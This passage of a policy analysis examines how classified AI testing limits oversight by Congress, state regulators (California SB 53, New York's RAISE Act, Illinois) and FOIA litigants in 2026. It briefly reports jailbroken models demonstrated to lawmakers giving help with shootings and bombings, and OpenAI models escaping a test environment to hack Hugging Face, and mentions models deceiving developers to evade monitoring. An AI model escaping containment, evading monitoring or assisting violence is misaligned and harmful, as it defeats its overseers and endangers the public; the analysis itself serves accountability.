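5. The Senate goes into closed session on the fourth day it sits after the referral and must finish by the ninth. It then votes in public, without debate, to publish some or all of the information, to keep it secret, or to let the committee decide.

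If senators moved quickly at every step, they could publish a contested test result in about a month, but they have never come close. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the committee had not used section 8 in nearly 40 years. Two of its members at the time, Ron Wyden and Tom Coburn, didn't know the power existed.

Some senators who wanted disclosure had also failed to get a vote or chosen not to seek one. In 2003, Bob Graham asked the committee to publish more of a congressional inquiry into the 11 September attacks. Its chair and senior Democrat refused without holding a vote, saying publication could harm counterterrorism work. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee a decade later, wanted to publish its report on the CIA's interrogation of prisoners. Point of Order's *SSCI’s Approach to Releasing its Classified Report Weakens the Senate’s Prerogatives* (2014) criticised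 her for never asking for a section 8 vote. She negotiated with the executive branch instead, and the committee published a redacted summary in December 2014, two years after approving the report.

Feinstein's partial success is some evidence that the section 8 power matters even when nobody uses it. Kate Martin of the Center for National Security Studies, a civil liberties group, told the Anchorage newspaper that section 8 was one of Congress's tools for negotiating a release. But two years of negotiation would be far too slow for AI, because the developer would have replaced the model several times before the public read its score.

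The House has a similar procedure, which its Intelligence Committee used in January 2018. Neither chamber appeared to have used its disclosure procedure before then, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2018). The committee's Republicans voted to publish a memo by their chair, Devin Nunes, about the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump adviser, and on the same day refused to publish the Democrats' reply. The FBI said publicly that the Nunes memo had "material omissions of fact", according to a resolution in the Congressional Record (2018) that strongly criticized the Republicans. The Democrats' memo was published with redactions about four weeks later. A committee majority that wanted to frighten or reassure the public about AI could use the same power to publish only the results that helped its case.

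According to the U.S. House of Representatives' rules manual, the disclosure procedure restricts only the Intelligence Committee, so the full House can itself release material that a member has properly presented in a secret session. The House seldom holds secret sessions, and the one in 2008 was its first in 25 years.

Members have reasons to avoid forcing the disclosure of classified information. The procedures are slow, and a member who forces a disclosure takes the blame if it does harm. She may also worry that agencies will tell her less afterwards. Lee Hamilton, a former chair of the House Intelligence Committee, thought the main reason was that Congress had been "far too deferential to the president" about classification.

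### What companies showed Congress in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new cyber-capable models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* described these as two separate classified briefings, citing one unnamed committee aide. Both companies acknowledged briefing Congress, but Axios did not quote either as saying the sessions were classified.

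The aide may well have been right. A company can't classify its own test results, but the discussion could have drawn on government secrets about, for example, threats to critical infrastructure or a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. Or the aide may have used "classified" loosely to mean private. In that case, at most a promise to the companies would stop the staff from repeating what they heard.

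Around the same time, presenters showed members of the committee "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards had been bypassed. The demonstration covered how to use such models to carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that what he saw after briefly typing in questions was "very scary." Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that most of it was "readily off the shelf" and that Congress was "light years behind."

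Pfluger and Ogles were free to talk about this briefing, and outsiders could run a similar test on publicly available models. The Government Accountability Office's covert tests later in the year supported the general point that people can get past commercial safeguards. The demonstration itself is weaker evidence because Axios did not name the models or say how often the method failed, and a presenter naturally shows an audience an attempt that worked.

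In May, Anthropic executives gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a model the company had held back from full public release. Members saw how the model could find software vulnerabilities and reason about them, a committee aide told Government Executive for its article *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. The article doesn't describe the session as classified. The aide said the session had reinforced how urgent it is to let federal agencies use the most advanced American models.

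That conclusion suited Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department. The department had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and members asked whether the dispute was affecting agencies' talks about using its models. This does not mean the demonstration was misleading, and members also discussed safeguards and the risks to water systems. But the vendor had chosen what to show them, and they had no published government evaluation of Mythos to compare it with.

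Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that chief executive Sam Altman would hold another round of briefings at the end of July to tell administration officials and lawmakers about the company's next family of models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Lehane promised "some really interesting capabilities", particularly for work, and argued in the same remarks for a coherent national standard for AI. The public could not test his claim about capabilities because OpenAI had not released the models. Members who attended would hear about the models from Altman while his company was lobbying them on how to regulate it.

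Members of Congress have good reason to listen to companies, which can tell them useful things that nobody else knows. However, these sessions gave members an impression of what the models could do without the information they needed to judge it, such as the number of attempts, the help the model received and the tasks it failed.

### How the limits affect votes and public debate

Secrecy may leave most members voting on the word of a few colleagues. There are precedents outside AI. In March 2024 a House committee approved a bill to force the sale of TikTok after a classified briefing that its members could not describe to voters. In October 2002 most senators reportedly voted on the Iraq war without reading the full classified intelligence estimate, although it was available to all of them. The Iraq vote suggests that inconvenience and lack of interest can keep members uninformed even when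 the rules allow them to read classified material.

Members rely on colleagues for ordinary bills too, since nobody can master every subject. A member who doubts a colleague's account of a tax bill can ask an outside economist to check it, but she can't send a classified AI score to a university laboratory. It is too early to say how much this restriction has affected AI legislation. Several bills and drafts were circulating in late 2026, and no vote on frontier AI is publicly known to have been decided by a classified test result.

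The evidence is stronger that secrecy can stop a briefed member from correcting a false statement. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, but he couldn't say so. The public found out three months later because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order. Wyden later credited Snowden with opening a debate that Wyden had tried for two years to start.

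The rules did leave Wyden some options. If he had known about section 8, he could have asked for a vote under it, though the committee's majority would probably have voted against him. He could have revealed the programme on the Senate floor without risking prosecution. He could also hint, and he had been warning since 2011 that the public would be shocked to learn how the government interpreted its surveillance powers, but few people understood what he meant.

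A similar problem could easily arise with AI. A member who leaves a classified briefing alarmed can say that the threat is urgent without giving details. A colleague who thinks the test described in the briefing was poorly designed can't explain why without revealing classified information. Public debate would then express more alarm than the briefed members feel as a group. The opposite bias could arise if officials said publicly that a model was safe and members had seen classified results that suggested otherwise. No example involving AI has been confirmed so far, but outsiders might not find out about one.

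Many members also lack the technical help to question how testers set up a test. Each representative's two cleared aides have to cover every classified subject. If the scores are Sensitive Compartmented Information, those aides can't read them, and the representative has to question the NSA's specialists alone or rely on committee staff.

This problem is serious, but Congress can partly get around it. Committees have cleared staff, and the Government Accountability Office employs cleared people who could examine a test on Congress's behalf. It is unclear how many cleared committee staff know enough about machine learning to find the flaws in a classified benchmark. Congress can also learn a lot from unclassified information. For example, a member can ask how many models the agencies have tested, or have an aide with a technical degree read a company's system card.

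### What members asked for in writing

Some members put their questions to the administration in letters. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

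Budd cited the Wall Street Journal in a footnote as his source for the instruction. He also wrote that the order let the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's text seems to leave that decision to the departments jointly building the process. So a senator from the President's own party was relying on a newspaper and an ambiguous public document, as any outsider would have to.

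On 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators sent a letter with nine questions to six senior officials (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They were responding partly to the Commerce Department's export controls of 12 June, which had led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users worldwide. The department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. It lifted the controls after 18 days, having negotiated privately with Anthropic.

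The senators asked what standards officials use to decide that a model is too risky, which agencies decide, and how they tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the classified benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators did not ask for a test score in any of their nine questions, so officials could have answered most of the questions without revealing anything that would help a hacker.

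The senators' warning that unpredictable American policy would drive customers to Chinese models deserved some scepticism. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse, but thought that the main attraction was cost, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

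Warner was one of the five. The Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) identified him as vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, which gives him about as much access as any senator has. He may have signed because his committee seat had not given him the answers, or because he knew some of them and wanted the administration to give them in public.

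Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August to ask about the reported decision to block CAISI's assessments, the loss of its two directors, and the deletion of documents about testing agreements (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for answers by 1 September. Khanna was especially concerned that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, because the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

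The last of these letters concerned the voluntary framework, which the White House had finished two months earlier but not released. Gold (2026) reported on 6 October, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, that two Democratic senators had asked administration officials how far the industry had influenced it.

It is unclear whether any of the officials replied to these four letters. They could have answered privately, and the senators could not have repeated anything in a classified annex. But as of November, the administration had not let CAISI resume publishing its research or released the framework.

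### The case for relying on cleared committees

A defender of the system could argue that it is working as Congress intended. The Senate created the Intelligence Committee so that a small group could examine secrets on behalf of everyone else, and told it to provide "vigilant legislative oversight". The committee can subpoena witnesses and documents, and it authorises the NSA's funding. It must also alert the Senate to any matter that needs the Senate's attention. If Cotton and Warner thought the NSA was exaggerating its results, they could tell Rudd so in private and threaten his budget, without revealing to foreign hackers which systems Mythos had broken into.

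This is a good argument for keeping the details of some tests within a committee, but a weaker one for the public trusting the outcome. Private oversight depends on agencies giving the committee the full results, staff being able to understand them, and members being willing to confront the executive branch, and the public can't observe any of these. The committee's record is also mixed. It produced a 6,000-page investigation of the CIA, but Wyden could not get the public to understand the telephone programme until someone leaked it.

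Congress can also question people in public. In early December 2026, senators questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the risk that advanced chips could reach China. Members heard from him once in private and once in public, and Elizabeth Warren used the case to argue that technology executives can't police themselves. A committee could do the same with AI testing by taking classified evidence in private and then asking officials in public about everything else.

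Democrats will find this easier after they take control of Congress in January 2027. In the minority, they have mostly had to rely on requests. In late October, for example, the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing about Trump's use of chatbots (FedScoop, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). As chairs, Democrats will be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas. They should also have the votes on the Senate Intelligence Committee to start the section 8 procedure.

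The new majority will not control the executive branch. Officials can resist a subpoena, and a court fight may last longer than a model stays on the market. Trump can object to a disclosure under section 8, and the full Senate would then have to overrule him for it to go ahead. Congress could pass a law giving itself access to the results, but he could veto it.

Committee chairs can address the shortage of technical staff themselves, since they decide which of their positions need clearances. A House chair could hire a machine-learning specialist, but the House doesn't allow interim clearances, so the specialist would have to wait for a full investigation before reading any classified test scores.

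## What state regulators can learn

A state regulator who wants the NSA's score for a frontier model has even less leverage than a member of Congress, because no state legislature controls the NSA's budget. Three states have instead passed laws that require developers to disclose their own findings. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

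### Why a clearance would not be enough

Few state officials hold security clearances. Executive Order 13549, which Obama signed in 2010, put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of a programme for sharing classified information with state and local officials. The programme mostly serves officials in homeland security, policing, emergency management and infrastructure protection. Their clearances normally stop at Secret, so most of them could not read the NSA's scores if those were Top Secret. Governors may receive classified information without a background investigation, but they can't pass that access on to their staff.

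California sends developers' confidential reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois sends them to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Some people in those offices probably have security clearances already. New York gave the job to its Department of Financial Services, where clearances are probably rarer. The federal government could clear state AI regulators, as it did senior state election officials after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. But Executive Order 14409 offers states defensive tools rather than test results, and it makes no provision for clearing their regulators.

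A state regulator with a security clearance would still have trouble using what she learned. If the NSA told her that a model had scored alarmingly high, she could not cite the score in a public rule, include it in a complaint against the developer, or mention it to a colleague in the attorney general's office who had no clearance. She could look for unclassified evidence of the same thing, but a pointed question to the company might reveal the classified information.

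### What developers must disclose

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

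The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy these definitions almost word for word. Their deadlines and checks on developers vary more.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
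| Publish a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of risk assessments and their results | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, though the summaries depend on the framework |
| Send the state confidential summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
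| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The public will not see most of what companies report in confidence. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. California also requires its emergency office to limit the internal-use reports to staff with "a specific need to know", which creates a small body of withheld information within the state government. Each state's legislators and governor are to receive an annual report on incidents without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

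Many serious events will not count as critical safety incidents. A theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if someone is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether OpenAI would have had to report this under SB 53 is debatable, since the attack apparently injured nobody and may have caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

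California acted on that attack, which OpenAI had discussed publicly, without needing a classified test result. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accused OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls.

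States could also miss some incidents that developers report to federal agencies. Under all three acts, the state may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that developers who use a substitute in New York must send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time. The California and Illinois acts contain no such requirement, so a developer there could comply by reporting only to the federal government. However, California would have difficulty designating the White House's voluntary framework, because a substitute must have equivalent standards for reporting incidents and the framework is unpublished.

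### Redactions, and who can challenge them

The three acts have nearly the same redaction rule. A developer may redact a published document as needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The company initially decides what national security requires, and it can redact a passage that no federal official has classified.

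Only a state attorney general can seek a penalty for an improper redaction, by suing the developer for publishing a document that does not comply with the act. None of the acts creates a separate appeal against redactions. The New York and Illinois acts also expressly give private citizens no right to sue, so a researcher who suspects a company has redacted an embarrassing test result can do little more than complain to the attorney general.

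The attorney general may be able to see the missing passage before deciding whether to sue, because state attorneys general can generally demand documents during an investigation, and California's can subpoena them. But the attorney general first needs a reason to suspect the redaction, which a company employee might provide. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, but New York dropped its own section on this, according to Cooley. However, neither a state subpoena nor a state whistleblower law can authorise anyone to hand over classified information. Even if the attorney general wins, the one-million-dollar penalty may have little effect, since it is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company that counts as large.

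Illinois comes closest to verifying that developers follow their own safety frameworks. Akerman, a law firm, observed that neither California nor New York yet had a clear way to do this. From 2028, companies must give the Illinois auditor access to the unredacted versions of published documents, but they can make the auditor read them on company premises and forbid notes. The state gets only a redacted copy of the audit report. The act lets the company keep the permitted redactions even when the attorney general asks to see the report, so seeing more would probably take a subpoena. Because the auditor is a private contractor, they can't read a classified NSA assessment without a clearance and a need to know.

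### A designated model in California

Suppose a large developer submits a new model under the voluntary framework, and the NSA's director designates it a covered frontier model. Officials choose to tell the company about the designation and the model's score. The company also owes California quarterly risk summaries and any incident reports.

The summaries come first because they cover internal use and so can fall due before release. The company must summarise its own assessments, which are not classified if it ran the tests for its own purposes. SB 53's redaction rule covers only documents that the company publishes, so it gives the company no express right to black out parts of a confidential summary. But SB 53 doesn't require the company to tell the state about the NSA's designation, so a state official could read a reassuring summary without knowing that the NSA had singled out the same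 model.

The company could also write a calm summary in good faith, because the NSA and California may be assessing different risks. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts toward catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that made human hackers much more effective might exceed the NSA's secret threshold without posing a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

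The developer next gives the model to some trusted partners. Giving it to the NSA for evaluation does not count as deployment under SB 53. Giving it to a power company to find security flaws in the company's network probably does, so the transparency report would be due by then, possibly weeks before the public can try the model. The developer could argue that the power company is mainly evaluating the model, and the act doesn't specify which purpose takes precedence when a partner both evaluates a model and uses it.

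In the report SB 53 requires, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. It may redact details such as the method the model used to get into a water plant's control system, as long as it explains the redaction. It cannot publish the NSA's score or threshold, because both are classified. SB 53 doesn't define "third-party evaluator", so it is unclear whether the developer must mention the NSA. Trump's order also doesn't say whether the designation itself is classified.

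A nondisclosure agreement could restrict the developer further. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. An agreement to keep only the NSA's findings secret would still let the company report its own. If the agreement covered everything about the model's cyber abilities, the company could claim that the agreement overrode part of its duty under SB 53. California might answer that a voluntary arrangement is not a contract, or that a company can't escape state law by signing one. Outsiders can't judge how serious this problem is without reading the framework and the agreements made under it. The RAISE Act and the main provisions of the Illinois act have no equivalent clause, although both acts allow redactions to comply with federal law.

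SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a developer's own tests found little risk and the NSA's found a lot. "Our tests showed low risk" would be true, but the developer would know of contrary evidence that it could not mention. A careful lawyer might advise the developer to add that its report doesn't cover government testing. It is unsettled whether omitting this caveat would break the law, and the attorney general would probably never learn of the question.

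Classification also complicates incident reporting. If the model deceives company engineers in ordinary use and the incident meets SB 53's definition, the company must report it within 15 days. If the same thing happens during a classified NSA test, the company may hear of it only in a classified briefing. SB 53 has no explicit exception for this situation. The company would still have to withhold the classified details, because a state law can't override federal secrecy rules and SB 53 yields to federal law that preempts it. It is less clear whether the company could notify California that an incident had occurred without giving details.

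### How far state disclosure can replace federal results

State disclosure can fill part of the gap the federal government leaves. The classified benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the state acts also cover weapons and loss of control. A developer risks more by lying in a state filing, which can bring a penalty, than by exaggerating in a private briefing to Congress. If a company publicly calls its model dangerous but claims the opposite in its transparency report, anyone can notice the contradiction.

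But these documents are the company's own account. The developer chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and writes the summary. No state act requires an outsider to check the work until the Illinois audits begin. Outsiders can learn from a transparency report that a company found its model safe enough to release, but not whether the NSA agreed.

People who want Washington to handle national security review have a reasonable case too. A model that can attack a power grid threatens every state at once, and a state emergency office lacks the NSA's security-cleared specialists and its intelligence about foreign hackers. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who opposes broad federal preemption, accepts that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter. Daniel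 Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, also said federal action would be preferable, according to Akerman.

This supports leaving classified tests to the NSA, but it doesn't mean states should stop asking companies for their own findings. Fiefia himself proposed a Utah law that would have made developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That objection is weak against these three acts, because most of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

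### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules impliedly override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main moves was a statute. EPIC argues that neither the President nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its AI act, and the state replaced the act with a milder one before the courts had settled the matter.

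The Justice Department has since folded that work into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which it announced on 5 November, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The administration has also had some success with lobbying. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that Fiefia's bill was "unfixable", and the bill died there, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

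Congress has clearer authority to override state laws. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). These are the main subjects of the three state acts.

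By 1 December Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with a Republican colleague, was revising it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her co-author had not agreed to the changes. If Congress passed the July version instead, developers could argue that it cancelled the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

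## What courts and public-records requests can bring out

Someone who can't get a record about AI testing from an official can seek it in court in two ways. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from a federal agency and sue if it refuses. A party to another kind of lawsuit can demand evidence from the opposing side. FOIA covers only federal agencies' records, so a researcher can't use it to request files from OpenAI. California can demand documents from OpenAI in its lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, though a judge may forbid the state from publishing them.

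### When an agency may refuse a request

Four of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most for AI testing:

- Exemption 1 covers information that an official has properly classified under an executive order.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute specifically protects from disclosure.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential business information that the agency obtained from someone outside the government.
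- Exemption 5 covers internal government communications that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision.

An agency that relies on one of these exemptions must still release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

The NSA hardly needs Exemption 1 to protect its AI scores. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 lets it withhold information about its activities even if the information is unclassified, and courts accept the Act as a ground for withholding under Exemption 3. In 2010 the privacy group EPIC requested the NSA's communications with Google after a cyberattack that Google had traced to China. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. A request for the NSA's score for OpenAI's Astra would probably get the same answer. CAISI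 has no comparable statute, so a request for one of its unclassified evaluations would have a better chance, although CAISI could still withhold what the developer had told it in confidence.

In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that judges had no power to question a classification in a Freedom of Information Act case. Congress changed the law a year later over President Ford's veto. A judge now decides afresh whether an agency may withhold records, the agency has to justify its refusal, and the judge may read the documents in private. The act's Exemption 1 applies only if officials followed the executive order on classification, so in principle a judge can reject a marking that an official used to hide an embarrassing test.

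In practice, the agency files a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Officials add sworn statements about the harm that disclosure would do, and the requester has to dispute them without having read the records. If the statements are reasonably detailed and nothing suggests bad faith, the judge usually accepts them. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, asks only whether the predicted harm is "logical or plausible."

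Courts have good reasons for this deference. A judge may not know enough about foreign intelligence services to see how they could combine a harmless-looking fact with others. An agency can also release a wrongly withheld record later, but it can't undo a mistaken release. For AI records, though, the later release may come too late to matter.

Judges who don't defer to an agency's prediction that disclosure would cause harm risk being overruled. In 2012 a federal judge in Washington ordered the US Trade Representative to release a classified paper about its position in trade talks that had ended years before. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order in 2013 because it thought the judge should have accepted the agency's prediction.

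### The suit over the White House framework

On 7 August 2026 the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asks for the text of the voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the names of the companies involved, and the legal authority behind it. It also asks for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration launched in July.

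None of this required the government to release a test score. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) said the group wanted only the procedures, which a White House official had already called unclassified, and was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered frontier model. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported the administration's position that some parts of the evaluation had to remain secret and that officials were not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

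ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group appealed to the office on 18 August (El-Mallawany 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*). On 1 September, having received no records from any of the four agencies, the group sued them in the federal district court in Washington.

The same day, Protect Democracy asked for a preliminary injunction to make the agencies hurry. FOIA gives priority to requesters who mainly distribute information to the public and can show that the public urgently needs the information they request. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by 15 September and, by 30 September, either release the records or justify withholding them. It noted that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose liability protections GOLD EAGLE depended on, was due to expire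 on 30 September, and that Congress was deciding whether to extend it. New models were also going through the secret review every few weeks.

Justin Hendrix, editor of the website Tech Policy Press, told the court that reporters couldn't check what officials said about the framework without its text (Hendrix, 2026, *Declaration of Justin Hendrix*). He also worried about favouritism towards well-connected companies. He had no evidence that it had happened, but said that journalists could not find out either way.

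The first records arrived quickly. By 15 September the Office of Science and Technology Policy had released 132 pages, which Protect Democracy gave to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. He learned little more than that Michael Kratsios, who directs the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

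Later on 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms given to companies for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming the trusted partners who get early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes.

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on 2 November that the government had refused despite the September agreement, but the refusal may not have broken that agreement. Protect Democracy's proposed timetable had allowed the agencies to justify withholding records. If the final agreement did the same, a letter citing exemptions would have satisfied it.

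The letter covered 30 records with a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the grounds that the government gave for each:

| Record | Pages | Withheld as classified? | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | Yes, Exemption 1 | Exemptions 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | No | Exemption 5 |
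| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | Yes, Exemption 1 | Exemptions 3 and 4 |

The government claimed that 53 of the 60 pages were classified, but it also cited at least two other grounds for withholding each of those pages. Even if a judge ruled that the framework was improperly classified, Protect Democracy would still have to defeat the claims under Exemptions 3 and 5 to read it.

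The use of Exemption 1 is odd because a White House official had said in August that the framework was not classified. The official may have been wrong, or may have meant only that most of it was unclassified. Someone may also have classified it after Protect Democracy asked for it. The Obama administration's order allows this if the government has not already released the information, but a senior official must direct it and consider each document separately. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." That wording doesn't quite match any of the three levels of classification, so the phrase doesn't show which level officials chose.

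Of the other grounds, Exemption 5 looks stronger for the draft executive order than for the framework. Trump signed the final order nine days after the date on the draft, so the draft is the kind of unfinished document the exemption is meant to protect. It is a strange answer to a request for the framework's legal authority, however, because it predates the framework. Officials had finished the framework itself, and courts generally don't let an agency hide rules it has adopted by calling them deliberations. The government also invoked the privilege for communications with the President, which can cover finished documents, but it would have trouble keeping that privilege for a text it had shown to companies.

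Exemption 3 may not cover the framework at all. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the law whose expiry Protect Democracy had cited as a reason for haste. The Act protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework's procedures themselves. The Exemption 4 claim is more reasonable, because the government said it had drawn up the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which companies normally keep private. If the emails contain the criteria officials used to choose among those customers, the confidentiality of the customer lists would not justify withholding those criteria.

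The government also said that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. A judge could read the seven-page framework in 15 minutes and see whether every sentence needs protection. But Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the exemptions as of 6 November, and none appears to have followed by early December.

The index shows that from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, until at least 17 September, officials were telling AI companies which trusted partners they had cleared. It describes these messages as being about access to a "covered model," which suggests that agencies have treated at least one model as covered. It doesn't identify the model or confirm that the NSA director formally designated it, and it lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

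The administration has used similar arguments to withhold records unrelated to AI. In November the Justice Department refused to release a memo on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar, partly citing presidential privilege, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). An anonymous White House official called this standard procedure. The two nonprofits seeking the memo had waited more than a year for the refusal.

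Protect Democracy received its refusal in 12 weeks, which is fast for a FOIA request. During that time, OpenAI began to release Astra, a model that had gone through the review.

### The state secrets privilege

A plaintiff may need secret evidence to prove a case. The government can block its use by claiming the state secrets privilege, even when it isn't a party to the lawsuit. The leading case on the privilege, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from a plane crash.

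In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, on a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 men on board died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the official accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal military secrets. It then refused to show the report to the trial judge, who ruled for the widows.

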